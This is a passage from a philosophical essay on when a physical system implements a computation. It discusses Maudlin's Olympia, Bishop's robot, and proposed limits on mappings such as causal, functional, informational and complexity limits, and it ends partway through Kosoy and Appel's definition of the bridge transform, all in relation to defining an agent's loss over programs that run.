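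The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache. The third implies that the toothache depends only on the arm and perhaps the floats, because nothing happens anywhere else. So the arm would still have the toothache if we took away the copies of Klara. But the arm alone only goes through a fixed list of moves, so the second claim implies that it has no toothache. Maudlin thinks computationalists can't reject the first claim, and that rejecting the second would abandon the idea that minds arise from complex computation. He therefore considers whether they could reject the third.

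Removing all the copies of Klara may seem like a large change, so Maudlin also describes smaller ones. Suppose we hang a thin metal plate between the gears of each copy, touching nothing. If a float freed a copy, its gears would hit the plate and jam, so Olympia no longer runs the program. Or suppose the chains slowly rust until they would break if pulled. On the computational theory, the toothache stops when the chains become too weak, although nothing ever pulls them.

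A computationalist could say that the physical activity differs in these cases because different conditionals are true of it. Maudlin answers with a pinball table. If we remove some pins that the ball never goes near, it follows the same path for the same reasons, even though some other launches would now send it along different paths than before. He also imagines an instrument that records every firing of every neuron. If two recordings of someone's brain match exactly, researchers would surely conclude that the person had the same experience both times. A computationalist would first have to ask whether anyone had cut a synapse between the recordings, even one that carried no signal during either.

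The pinball example shows that the same events can occur while different conditionals are true, but it doesn't show that experience depends only on events. Maudlin supports that claim with intuitions he admits are "not sacrosanct". He adds that computationalists rely on similar intuitions when they argue that replacing neurons with silicon wouldn't affect a mind, because the pattern of signals would stay the same. Computationalists could reply that a well-made chip preserves the conditionals too, so their argument doesn't assume that only activity matters.

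Maudlin concludes that running a program isn't enough for having a mind, but he allows that it may be necessary, and he has no objection to conscious machines made of silicon or water pipes. He suggests that the physical activity in a system must itself support the conditionals, whereas in Olympia one set of parts is active and another supports the conditionals.

### Bishop's robot

Bishop reaches a similar conclusion in *Counterfactuals cannot count* by removing parts from a machine instead of adding them. He points out that a program branches only if its input can vary. One of his examples, taken from Alan Turing, is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone applies a brake. If the brake stays off, the wheel goes through its positions in a fixed order, like an automaton without inputs.

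Suppose that a robot has experiences because of the program it runs. A red square stays in front of its camera, and the robot keeps reporting the square's colour. One by one, we replace the program's branching points with direct steps to the states that the robot will enter anyway, until no branches remain. After each change, the robot still goes through the same states and gives the same reports. Bishop asks when its experience of bright red would fade. He concludes that its experience stays the same throughout, because each change removes only states that the robot was never going to enter. He adapted this from the "fading qualia" argument in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), in which silicon chips gradually replace neurons.

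The stripped robot goes through a single series of states, and Putnam's method can match such a series to any open system, such as a rock. Bishop argues that if the robot has its experience because it goes through those states, then the rock has that experience too.

Bishop's argument needs a much weaker claim than Putnam's theorem. If a program receives a 0 or a 1 at each of 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 possible series of inputs. To implement the program, a rock would have to respond correctly to all of them, but Bishop only has to match the rock's states to the program's states for one series. He can therefore grant that the rock doesn't implement the program and still claim that the rock has the experience.

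The argument has two weak points. First, replacing a choice with a direct step removes the robot's check of its input as well as the unused states. If we kept the checks and deleted only the code that the robot won't execute, everything that happens would stay the same, but the robot would still be sensitive to its input, since a blue square might make it crash. Second, the step from the stripped robot to the rock is doubtful, because the robot still has a mechanism that takes it from each state to the next, while the rock has only a series of conditions that someone has labelled to match. Someone who agrees that unused branches don't matter can therefore still deny that the rock sees red.

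### Replies to Maudlin and Bishop

Chalmers briefly discusses Maudlin's argument in a note to his 1996 paper. He replies that conditionals about transitions that never happen are part of what it is to have a computational organization, but grants that the argument deserves in-depth treatment. His reply explains why a computationalist can't simply drop the conditionals, but not how they could affect an experience such as a toothache.

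According to Bishop, Chalmers also objected that the stripped robot, unlike the original, is insensitive to its input and "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop answers by imagining damage to the original robot that permanently leaves an image of a red square in the memory that stores pictures from its camera. The robot now reports red whatever is in front of it, but its program reads the same numbers as before, so its experience shouldn't change. The example shows at most that experience doesn't require sensitivity to the outside world. The program would still respond correctly if someone changed the stored image, so the conditionals inside the robot still hold. Chalmers can answer this as he did the case of people whose senses don't work.

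Chalmers's view is more plausible for abilities than for feelings. Maudlin agrees that intelligence, unlike a tickle, depends on what someone would do. But he thinks the difficulty returns whenever someone exercises an ability. If Olympia's arm goes through the steps of solving a problem, the computationalist has to say that Olympia solves it intelligently without the metal plates but stupidly with them.

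One could also accept that the robot's experience fades while its reports stay the same. Mallah, who defends requirements about states that don't occur, uses what he calls the partial-brain argument against neural-replacement arguments in general. *Conscious Computations* instead argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. If a computation is an actual passage from input to output, it may not include machinery that takes no part in that passage.

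Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, gives an account of computing on which idle machinery is irrelevant. A disposition is a tendency a thing has because of its own nature, such as the fragility of glass. On Klein's account, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. A system can therefore run a program on some inputs even if it couldn't run it on others. If we remove every gear from Klara that doesn't turn during the run, the remaining gears still drive one another because of their shape and stiffness, so the stripped Klara presumably still runs the program on this tape.

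Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, describes this as an attempt to keep rocks from having minds while letting experience depend only on activity, and argues that it fails. One difficulty is saying which dispositions a run has to exercise. A rock also passes from one condition to the next because of what it is made of. If any dispositions will do, we can label the rock's conditions so that they match the run. If each step must be a response to the digit on the tape, the rock probably fails, and so does Olympia's arm. But a step is a response to a 1 only because a 0 would have led to something else, which is again a fact about what didn't happen.

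This kind of counterfactual is easier to accept than the one in Olympia. If an unexpected digit would make the stripped Klara jam, it can pass the test without spare parts. The gears that would jam are the same ones that turn during the actual run.

### Two outcomes that differ in a spare part

Maudlin and Bishop write about experience, but Klein notes that the problem arises in any domain that depends on actual activity. Value may be such a domain. If the value of an outcome depends only on what happens in it, idle machinery can't make that outcome better or worse, whatever the truth about consciousness.

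Suppose that Olympia's arm goes through a run of program S, which represents someone suffering and raises the loss by 10, and that nothing else in the universe runs S. In one outcome, the copies of Klara are ready to take over. In the other, a metal plate hangs between the gears of each copy. Everything that happens is the same in both outcomes. The loss from S could take three forms:

| Loss without plates | Loss with plates | What the agent has to accept |
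|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Plates that touch nothing prevent the suffering |
| 10 | 10 | The arm's fixed series of moves is enough to run S |
| 0 | 0 | Olympia doesn't run S, although it satisfies the conditionals |

A loss based on Chalmers's conditionals gives 10 and 0. This is consistent. The plates are physical objects, so the two outcomes differ physically, and observers who agree about the plates will agree about the loss. But the agent would give up the happy afternoon of program H, which is worth 1, to insert them. It could also deal easily with a computer that was about to run S on a known input by cutting out the branches that the run wouldn't use and letting the computer continue, even though the simulated person would cry out exactly as before.

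We could soften this by lowering the loss gradually as more of the conditionals fail, so that one severed synapse hardly matters. The plates would still change the loss, because they disable all the spare machinery at once.

Some reasonable values depend on things that never happen. If someone spends a pleasant evening in a room and never tries the door, many people would think it matters whether the door was locked. An agent could care about spare machinery in the same way. But people who want to prevent S usually care about how the suffering feels, so they would have to believe that the plates change the feeling.

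Reducing Suffering's *Dissolving confusion about consciousness* offers a way to avoid that belief. It treats consciousness as a category into which we sort minds, and compares asking whether a digital mind is really conscious to asking whether a rock that people eat on is really a table. On this view, the plates don't remove a hidden feeling, so we only have to decide whether we want our concern for a mind to depend on them. Maudlin's examples then give us reasons not to want this, rather than refuting a theory about what consciousness is.

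A loss that gives 10 in both outcomes doesn't depend on the plates, but it also no longer depends on what programs would do. Suppose one robot helps everyone who asks, and another would betray them for a bribe that nobody ever offers. If the robots go through the same states, this loss gives them the same value. It depends only on the series of states, and Bishop's rock goes through any such series, so the loss is constant again unless some other condition excludes the rock.

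Under a loss that gives 0 in both outcomes, Olympia doesn't run S, because its moving parts don't respond to the tape. The agent then has to look inside a machine to find out whether it runs S, since Olympia and Klara would respond in the same way to different tapes. Someone could also hang a plate between two of Klara's own gears that don't turn during the run. If the plate makes no difference there either, a machine can run S on one tape without being able to run it on others. The loss then needs a condition on how each state actually produces the next, strict enough to exclude rocks.

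## Causal limits and limits on the mapping

Putnam claimed that each of his rock's states caused the next, but only in a sense of "cause" that also lets a man's twitch cause a glass to break. Chrisley objects that this sense is too weak. He argues that if computation requires inputs, outputs and causation in the full sense, then not everything runs every automaton. Other philosophers limit the mapping, for example by requiring it to be short or to group similar states together.

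### Causes, inputs and outputs

On a causal account, a mapping counts only if each physical state causes the system to enter a state mapped to the next computational one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the rock that warms in the morning sun. The sun heats the rock, so being at temperature T doesn't cause it to reach T+1, and the rock doesn't compute 0101. Putnam's mapping fails for a similar reason, because what his rock does next depends partly on outside influences.

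A laptop also depends on its surroundings, since it stops without electricity. But the power supply is the same whether the next digit will be 0 or 1, so the digits already in the laptop determine which it will be. The rock's next digit is determined by the sun and the clouds.

A causal requirement alone doesn't exclude enough mappings. Each state of a watch causes the next, so a watch with a dial still implements every inputless automaton. If a computation is a causal structure and everything has one, then every object computes something. The encyclopedia calls this causal pancomputationalism. Like other limited versions of pancomputationalism, it doesn't undermine a loss defined over computations.

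A causal account is also hard to apply across all theories of physics. Many theories don't mention causes, and under their equations the present often determines the past as well as the future, so the equations don't show which state produced which. The agent would need a definition of "cause" that works for all of them, such as "changing this would change that", and a rule for which changes to consider. Requiring inputs and outputs raises a similar problem, because the loss must then specify what counts as an input or output in every universe.

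Frances Egan's *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* ties the mapping to an ability we want to explain, such as detecting edges in a scene or grasping objects. The mapping specifies the causal organization responsible for that ability. A rock can't detect edges, so a mapping from the rock to an edge-detecting program explains nothing. This approach makes sense in neuroscience, where researchers begin with an ability. But an agent that cares about suffering would first have to decide which abilities a sufferer must have.

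### States that belong together

Putnam joined s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ into a single state A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Godfrey-Smith argues that physical states may stand for the same computational state only if they are physically similar.

A rock looks much the same at every minute, so s₁ and s₃ probably are similar, but s₁ is at least as similar to s₂, which counts as B. The condition therefore has to be that the states in a group resemble one another more than they resemble states outside it. This condition blocks both Putnam's mapping and the mapping of the watch. If readings 1, 3 and 5 count as A and readings 2 and 4 as B, each reading is closer to its neighbours in the other group than to anything in its own.

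Chalmers doubted that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings. To see why, suppose a wire can be at 1, 4 or 9 volts, and we have to sort these voltages into two groups of similar states. On a linear scale, 4 goes with 1 because it is closer to 1 than to 9. On a logarithmic scale, which engineers also use, 4 goes with 9, because 9 is only 2.25 times 4 but 4 is four times 1.

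The condition could also exclude ordinary computers. A 1 can be a charge in a memory chip, a magnetized patch on a disk or a pulse of light in a cable, and these have little in common apart from their role. Godfrey-Smith suggests combining similarity with Chalmers's requirement of separate components, so that states are compared only within each component. This works for a single chip, but when a computer moves data from a chip to a disk, the same component of the program passes from one kind of material to another.

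### Functions and contents

On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a system needs more than a suitable mapping to compute. It must be a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the parts of the digestive system do. It must also have the function of processing strings of digits, or similar things, by a rule that concerns only the differences between the parts of those strings. The same rule could therefore apply to voltages, magnets or gears. A stomach has a function, but not one of this kind. A rock has no parts with functions, so none of Putnam's mappings makes it compute.

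The mechanistic account allows a computer to make mistakes. If a calculator is given 2 + 2 and displays 5, a causal account implies that it correctly computed some other function, while the mechanistic account implies that it failed to add. This is useful to engineers, but it has an odd result for a loss over computations. Suppose a computer built to run program H, the happy afternoon, develops a fault and goes through exactly the steps of program S, in which someone suffers. On the mechanistic account, it has failed to run H, but it never had the function of running S, so the loss may not count the suffering.

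On a common view, things get their functions from designers or natural selection. A brain that formed by chance would then have no functions, even if it matched yours atom for atom. If computation requires functions, that brain would compute nothing, and its owner's pain would not affect the loss. Shagrir agrees with Piccinini that a mapping to an automaton isn't enough for computation, but he doubts that functions of this kind are the missing requirement.

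Giunti (2017), in *What is a Physical Realization of a Computational System?*, also begins with a machine's organization. He objects to defining implementation as a mapping between two mathematical systems, because the physical system is then only another abstraction, and we would still have to say what makes a real object an instance of it. In his definition, a computational system has three parts:

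1. A mathematical part, which gives the possible states and the rule for moving between them.
2. A set-up, which consists of a description of how a certain type of machine works and all the real objects that fit the description.
3. An interpretation, which identifies each component of the mathematical state with a quantity that can vary in those objects.

For a Turing machine, the description covers the tape, the head, the internal memory and the control unit. It also includes a *causal scheme* that specifies how a run starts and ends and requires that nothing outside interferes during it. A rock in the sun fails the last condition, and it has no head that reads and writes. But Giunti's description already uses words such as "cell" and "symbol". If we may call any region of a wall a cell and any of its conditions a symbol, we can give the wall a tape, just as Copeland gave it registers. The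 definition excludes this only if some other rule settles what a cell is. Giunti also accepts that real objects fit the description only to a degree.

Shagrir's own account is semantic. A system computes if it implements some formalism, some of its physical quantities represent things in another domain, and relations among its states mirror relations among those things. A navigation computer meets all three conditions, because its numbers stand for places and the distances it calculates match those on the ground. Shagrir denies that stomachs, hurricanes and rocks have the required semantic properties, but he accepts that every physical system could compute something under certain circumstances.

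If what a system represents depends on its surroundings, two physically identical systems can compute different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two systems that process the same internal symbol, one living among bodies of water and the other among bodies of "twater", a different substance that looks the same. On one version of the semantic account, they are in different computational states. A loss based on this version might treat two identical brains differently because one is near water and the other is near twater. Other versions avoid this by making content depend only on what is inside the system, or by using only mathematical contents such as numbers.

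Another doubt is that in a sealed simulation that nobody built for a purpose, the states of a simulated person who suffers may not represent anything outside the computer. Someone could reply that they represent the simulated surroundings, but then we need a reason to say that the simulation contains surroundings at all, and the account of implementation was supposed to supply that reason. According to the encyclopedia, the semantic account also no longer rules out any computation if anything can represent anything under a free interpretation, and the assignment of functions has to be restricted for the same reason.

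Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, rejects both causal and semantic limits. He defends the simple mapping account and accepts that implementation is something an observer ascribes. That position is consistent, but a loss based on it would have the same faults as a loss based on Searle's observers.

### Short mappings and easy mappings

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, compares rival interpretations of a physical system by their simplicity. An interpretation maps the system's physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and the machine's inputs to things one can do to the system. It must also preserve the machine's counterfactuals. Among interpretations that do, simpler ones are better. One measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest program that turns a physical description of the system into the computational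 one.

Judging mappings by length alone would favour trivial machines, as Tomasik's weights do, so Millhouse's criterion compares the machine's complexity with the mapping's. Suppose a program takes 10 million bits to write down. A mapping from a laptop's voltages to the program's states might need only 100,000 bits, a saving of 9.9 million, because the program is already stored in the laptop's memory. A rock provides little more than a series of distinct physical states, so a mapping from the rock has to contain the program itself and needs at least about 10 million bits, which saves nothing.

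The computer scientist Scott Aaronson judges a mapping by how much computation it takes to apply. In *Why Philosophers Should Care about Computational Complexity* (2011), he considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess. To use the waterfall, we would have to translate a chess position into a state of the water, let the water fall and translate the result into a move. Falling water has nothing to do with chess, so we would have to compute the move during one of the translations. We could then find the move just as quickly without the waterfall. Aaronson concludes that the claim means something only if we can carry out the translations with computing power too weak to solve the chess problem on its own.

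Let *e* translate a position *x* into a state of the water, let *W* be the water's fall, and let *d* translate the resulting state into a move. The move is then *d*(*W*(*e*(*x*))). The waterfall contributes something only if *e* and *d* together are much easier to calculate than the move. A laptop meets this condition, because typing in a position and reading a move from the screen take the same small effort however hard the position is. Copeland's labels for the wall and Scheutz's recipe both fail it, because all the computing happens in the labelling.

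In *When does a physical system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013) address the related problem that there is no agreed way to tell whether a system is acting as a computer. According to the encyclopedia, their condition requires that the physical states predict the computation's transitions. A mapping constructed from a finished run fails this condition because it predicts nothing. However, if "predict" means that somebody can use the system to find an unknown answer, the account needs a user, and a brain that nobody uses in this way would be a problem for it.

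Aaronson's comparison works best for a whole class of problems. Perfect play on an *n*-by-*n* chessboard takes time that grows exponentially with *n*, so we can ask whether the work of translating grows as fast. But a loss may depend on one run of S on one input, which has no growth rate, so we then have to compare actual amounts of work.

For a single run, limits on a mapping's length and work are more effective together, because a mapping can meet one by exceeding the other. Suppose S takes 10¹⁵ steps and we try to find it in a rock that acts only as a counter. The mapping could contain a table of S's state at every step, which is quick to use but has 10¹⁵ rows. It could instead contain the rule of S and calculate each state from the start, which may take few bits but up to 10¹⁵ steps of work. Or it could store every 32-millionth state, which requires about 32 million rows and at most about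 32 million steps to reach any state in between. However we space the stored states, the number of rows multiplied by the maximum number of steps is about 10¹⁵. If we allow at most a million rows and a million steps, the product is only 10¹², so the rock does not count as running S.

Under the same limits, the rock would count as running an episode that takes a million steps, since a thousand rows and a thousand steps would be enough. We would therefore have to tighten the limits for shorter programs, and any exact choice seems arbitrary. We could avoid a sharp cutoff by giving less weight to mappings that are longer or take more computation, as Tomasik does for length.

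Encryption raises the question of whether an easy mapping only has to exist or someone must be able to find it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting them. Suppose a computer runs S encrypted this way. Anyone with the key has a short, quick mapping from the computer's memory to the states of S, while anyone without it could search for longer than the age of the universe without finding one. If the mapping only has to exist, S runs no matter who has the key, but the agent may be unable to find out whether it does. If someone must be able to find the mapping, destroying the key could end the suffering without changing anything in the computer.

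### Equal information

The most detailed recent proposal is the robust mapping account, which Anderson and Piccinini developed in a 2024 book and summarize in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*. Its central condition, *physical–computational equivalence*, is that a system's physical states must carry exactly the same information about the course of the computation as the computational states they stand for.

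Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, distinguishes three grades of description. A description is weak if it maps physical states to computational ones and matches every computational transition to a lawful physical change. It is robust if it also satisfies the condition on information, and strong if an agent could also use the system to compute. Implementation requires a robust description but not a strong one.

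Putnam's rock fails this condition because its physical state carries information about the run that the automaton's state does not. In the run ABABABA, someone who knows only that the automaton is in A can't tell which of four minutes it is, but someone who knows that the rock is in s₃ can tell that it is the third. If the four minutes are equally likely, the extra information amounts to two bits.

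Kersten reports that Anderson and Piccinini use the same condition against a construction based on Chalmers's. In the clock and dial example, for instance, the system counted as A when the clock read 3, whether the dial was at 1 or 2. But if the dial was at 2, the previous state was D, whereas if we know only that the system is in A, the previous state could have been either B or D. The condition also seems to exclude Chalmers's three growing strings, since each string records everything that has happened so far.

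Equal information alone does not exclude Putnam's mapping if the program never returns to an earlier overall state, perhaps because it counts its own steps. The mapping then pairs each region of the rock's path with a different state, so the region carries exactly as much information as the state. To exclude it, Anderson and Piccinini need their further requirement that parts of the system stand for each value of each variable. Some part of the rock must then stand for each of the program's memory bits. If a bit is 0 at a thousand different steps, that part's condition at each of those steps must carry no more information than the 0 does. On Putnam's assumptions, the rock's condition always indicates the time, and the same is probably true of any large part of it.

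Taken literally, the condition would also exclude real computers. A memory chip warms up as a program runs, so its exact physical state reveals how long the program has been running. We therefore have to treat the temperature as irrelevant. In *Mapping Robustly, Mechanisms Out*, on The Brains Blog, Miłkowski considers whether someone could abuse this by declaring inconvenient states irrelevant. He thinks this is unlikely to work, because leaving states out could disrupt the match in information. The rock example supports his view, because if we ignore everything about the rock that reveals the time, nothing is left that alternates between A and B.

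Anderson and Piccinini make a point much like Aaronson's in their reply to Miłkowski. A strong description requires the system itself to do all the computing, with none left to the devices that encode inputs, read outputs or control the steps. They treat this as part of being usable, though a machine too large for anyone to use could still implement a computation.

The account causes serious problems for a loss over computations. Anderson and Piccinini conclude that it rules out both limited and unlimited pancomputationalism, so an ordinary diamond would probably run nothing, and an agent that wants diamonds would have to want computers that simulate them. They also think that consciousness most likely involves physical qualities as well as computation. If so, a loss that depended only on which programs run would leave out part of what matters about minds. Kersten finds their argument about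 consciousness hasty. They reject illusionism because people do have conscious experiences, but he replies that an illusionist can deny that consciousness is what some philosophers take it to be without denying that it exists.

Critics have also asked how the account fits with Piccinini's earlier mechanistic account. Kersten wonders whether the earlier account is now obsolete. Danielle Williams, in a commentary for The Brains Blog, points out that the book relies on robust mappings for artifacts but returns to mechanisms for brains, so its unified account needs two theories. Anderson and Piccinini reply to Miłkowski that the two accounts are compatible and that their requirement about parts is itself mechanistic.

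David Wolpert and Jan Korbel count more natural systems as computing. The Santa Fe Institute's *What does it mean to compute?* (2026) describes their method for finding computations in things nobody built as computers, by mapping them to abstract machines. In a network of chemical reactions, for instance, the input is the initial concentration of each chemical and the output is the concentration when the reactions stop. This breadth would suit an agent that cares about diamonds. Korbel stresses that the mapping is explicit, but Putnam's was too, so an agent would still need a rule that excludes mappings like Putnam's.

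### Several computations in one machine

Even if one of these limits excludes Putnam's rock, a working computer may still run more than one computation. The circuit that computes AND or OR, depending on which voltage we call 1, is a simple example. We can also decide separately for each of its three wires whether high voltage means 1 or 0, which gives eight labellings. Each produces a different function, and in all eight the output is 1 for one or three of the four pairs of inputs. There are 16 functions from two binary digits to one, and no labelling makes the circuit compute any of the other eight, such as "exactly one input is 1".

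The eight functions differ only in what we call the two voltages, so an agent that says it wants AND and dislikes OR has a preference about names. If renaming 0 and 1 is harmless, a loss function should score AND and OR the same, and the dispute disappears.

This answer doesn't work if the two descriptions group the voltages differently. Philosophers often discuss a gate that distinguishes three levels of voltage. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case.

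| Inputs | Output | If middle counts as 0 | If middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| High, middle | Middle | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| High, low | Middle | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Middle, low | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

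High counts as 1 and low as 0 in both columns, but the gate computes AND in the first and OR in the second. Both mappings group neighbouring voltages, so similarity is no reason to prefer either. The gate's causal behaviour is the same under both, and both are short and easy to apply.

The condition of equal information seems to exclude both the AND and the OR descriptions. In the AND column, low and middle both count as 0. A low output shows that both inputs were 0, but an output of 0 could also mean that one of them was 1. The OR column loses information in the same way, because middle and high both count as 1. Only a description with three values meets the condition. This agrees with Anderson and Piccinini's claim that arguments for the indeterminacy of computation depend on groupings their condition forbids. But the condition doesn't settle whether the simpler two-level circuit computes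 AND or OR, because swapping the labels of two voltages doesn't change how much information they carry.

Hemmo and Shenker call a modest version of Putnam's result the *multiple-computations theorem*. According to the theorem, even under stricter accounts of implementation, some fairly simple systems that are complex enough to compute run more than one computation at a time. They regard this as uncontroversial and explain it with statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that relates the behaviour of whole systems to that of their particles. A system's exact condition is its *microstate*, and a *macrostate* is a set of microstates that are alike in some respect, such as volume. We can divide the same microstates into macrostates in infinitely many ways. A computation consists of how the microstate changes plus a choice of which macrostates to call 0 and 1, and physics determines only how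 the microstate changes.

Hemmo and Shenker argue that a system's surroundings can't determine which of its macrostates matter for computation, because the surroundings have many macrostates too. Our eyes do respond to some of a laptop's macrostates and ignore others, since its screen has pixels of a size and colour they can detect. But a measuring device may interact with a system through electromagnetism and gravity at once, and each interaction links a different feature of the device to a different feature of the system. We can't pick out one link without first picking out one feature of the device. If we use a second device to pick that feature, we face the same problem again, and so on without end.

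Hemmo and Shenker stop this regress by identifying mental states with particular macrostates of the brain. The macrostate that is the observer's experience then determines which features of the laptop the observer sees. Their view singles out a computation, but it also implies that only brains with the right physical features have minds. Anyone who adopts this view gives up the idea that a mind could run in silicon, and with it the main reason for defining a loss over computations.

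A loss doesn't have to single out one computation, because it can count them all. Suppose H is worth −1 and S is worth 10, as before, and three computers run the following programs under an account that allows several at once:

| Computer | Programs it runs | Loss if the agent switches on only this one |
|---|---|---|
| First | H and a program that doesn't matter | −1 |
| Second | H and S | 9 |
| Third | Only programs that don't matter | 0 |

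The agent should switch on the first computer. The lists of programs differ here, unlike under Putnam's theorem, so the agent loses only the ability to separate programs that always run together. If every computer that ran H also ran S, the agent would have to give up happy afternoons to avoid S.

It's hard to say how common such pairs are. Relabelling a circuit's wires never turns a gate like AND into one that checks whether exactly one input is 1, so two unrelated programs are unlikely to share a circuit just because of labels. Different groupings allow more variety. In their reply to Curtis-Trudel in The Brains Blog's *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism*, Anderson and Piccinini deny that physical systems have unique computational descriptions, but the extra computations they allow are mostly simpler ones contained in a larger one. A computer that runs S also runs parts of S,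 and it doesn't seem absurd for a loss to count those parts too.

Hemmo and Shenker call the result for brains the many-minds problem, because one brain might have several whole minds, although each of us seems to have only one. But if two minds shared a brain, each would presumably seem to itself to be the only one. A loss could include both minds, but it would be difficult to find out what the second one was like.

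### The proposals and the four requirements

The table below compares the proposals on the four requirements for a loss over computations.

| Limit on mappings | Do some programs run and others not? | Can the agent affect which run? | Do observers agree? | Does harmless redescription change nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes, inputs and outputs (Chrisley) | Mostly, if inputs and outputs are of fixed physical types | Yes | Yes, given a definition of "cause" | Doubtful, because of those types |
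| Similar states (Godfrey-Smith) | Yes | Yes | Only with a shared measure of similarity | No, as with volts and logarithms |
| Functions (Piccinini) | Yes, but diamonds run nothing | Yes, perhaps even by changing a machine's purpose | Only if functions don't depend on the observer | Probably |
| Contents (Shagrir) | Yes | Yes, perhaps even by changing its surroundings | Only if contents don't depend on the observer | Probably |
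| Short mappings (Millhouse) | Yes, as a matter of degree | Yes | Only with a shared programming language | Not always |
| Easy mappings (Aaronson) | Yes, for long programs | Yes | Yes, if the mapping only has to exist | Mostly, if converting between descriptions is easy |
| Equal information (Anderson and Piccinini) | Yes, but diamonds probably run nothing | Yes | Yes, given shared probabilities | Doubtful, because of the division into parts |

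Accounts of computation that appeal to functions or contents may make computation depend on an interpreter again, as Searle claimed. Suppose an agent builds an exact duplicate of a computer that runs S, but intends it as a paperweight. If the maker's intentions determine an artifact's function, the duplicate doesn't run S, and the agent has prevented suffering by intending a different use for an identical object. Basing functions on natural selection avoids this problem for brains but doesn't settle what functions computers have. Similarly, if a machine's states represent whatever its users take them to represent, users can change which programs run by interpreting the states differently.

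The choice of programming language is a smaller problem for short mappings. A mapping written in one language can be used in another by adding a translator, so the choice of language changes every length by at most the size of that translator. If the mappings for a laptop and a rock differ by millions of bits and the translator takes a few thousand, all observers will rank the two in the same order. They may still disagree when the lengths are close.

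The language used to describe the physical system matters more. A short mapping has to start from some description, such as a list of voltages or the positions of atoms, and robust mappings start from a system already divided into parts. Physicists have good reasons to divide a laptop into chips and wires, but a theory whose basic objects are fields or strings doesn't include that division. An agent that considers many theories would therefore need either a way to find the parts or a test for whether a program is running that doesn't depend on them.

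## The bridge transform as a test of whether a program runs

Kosoy explained the idea behind the bridge transform to Filan using a program that outputs either 0 or 1, where we don't know which. We compare the physical world as it would be if the output were 0 with the world as it would be if the output were 1. If the two look completely different, the universe runs the program. The more they overlap, the less likely it is that the program runs, and if they look the same, we can't be sure that it does. The bridge transform doesn't divide the world into parts or match physical states to the states of a program.

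Her example is a computer working on a calculation whose result we don't know yet. We also don't know what number will appear on the screen. The two uncertainties are connected, because whatever number appears will be the result. Nothing similar connects the calculation to a rock on the desk.

An agent can use the same comparison to find itself in the world. A theory of physics predicts that the agent will see a red room if, under that theory, how the universe looks depends on which hand the agent's program raises in response to a red room.

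An agent can compare what the world would be like under different outputs of a program as long as its hypothesis leaves the output open, even though the actual output is as fixed as the value of 7 × 9. To find what the hypothesis implies for an output of 0, the agent keeps only the part that assigns zero probability to an output of 1.

### Beliefs about programs and physics

To turn this comparison into a definition, Kosoy and Appel begin with the set Γ of *computational universes*. Each computational universe *y* assigns an output to every program under consideration. If there are only two programs, P and Q, and each outputs 0 or 1, Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is P's output and the second is Q's. Only one of them is correct, but the agent may not know which. Some programs never stop and so have no output, but Kosoy told Filan that *y* can assign them one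 anyway, because no observation could contradict it.

Each hypothesis also has its own set Φ of possible physical states. The definition treats Φ as a plain list of possibilities and does not use space, time or causes.

A hypothesis Θ is about pairs (*y*, *x*), where *y* is a computational universe and *x* is a physical state. A *contribution* gives each pair a number of at least 0, as a probability distribution does, but the numbers add up to at most 1 rather than exactly 1. This is convenient because the definition of the bridge transform sometimes deletes some of the weight. Θ is a set of contributions, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about them, meaning that it has no view about which is more likely to be right. If Θ contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one, and if it contains two, it contains every mixture of them.

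The last ingredient is α, the set of computational universes that the physical state leaves open. A program runs according to α if it has the same output in every member of α. For example, if P's output is 1 and Q's is 0, α could be any of the following:

| What the physical state depends on | α | Programs that run |
|---|---|---|
| Both outputs | {10} | P and Q |
| Only P's output | {10, 11} | P |
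| Only whether the outputs are equal | {01, 10} | Neither |
| Neither output | {00, 01, 10, 11} | Neither |

If the physical state depends only on whether the outputs are equal, neither program runs, but physics still fixes the fact that their outputs differ. So α can contain more information than a list of the programs that run. A program can also run in part, for instance if the physical state depends only on whether its output is even or odd.

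We can use α to settle the dispute about whether a circuit computes AND or OR. Suppose one input wire is at 5 volts when P outputs 1, the other is at 5 volts when Q outputs 1, and the physical state records only the voltage of the output wire. The circuit outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. A reading of 5 volts is therefore consistent only with 11, and a reading of 0 volts with 00, 01 and 10. Someone who calls 5 volts "0" will describe the circuit as an OR gate but get the same α, because its members are outputs of P and Q, not names for voltages.

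### The definition

The correct computational universe must be one of those that the physical state leaves open, so *y* must be a member of α. Kosoy and Appel write elΓ for the set of all pairs (*y*, α) that meet this condition. The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is a set of contributions over triples (*y*, α, *x*). A contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if:

1. supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ
2. for every function *s*: Γ → Γ, pr(χ · (*s* × id × id)∗θ) ∈ Θ

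The support of θ, or supp θ, is the set of triples to which θ gives some weight. The first condition therefore means that θ gives weight only to triples in which *y* is a member of α. To check the second condition, we go through these steps:

1. Choose a function *s* that replaces each computational universe with another one or leaves it as it is.
2. Move the weight on each triple (*y*, α, *x*) to (*s*(*y*), α, *x*). The asterisk stands for this step, and "id" means that α and *x* stay the same.
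3. Delete any weight that is now on a triple whose computational universe is not in its α. This is the work of χ.
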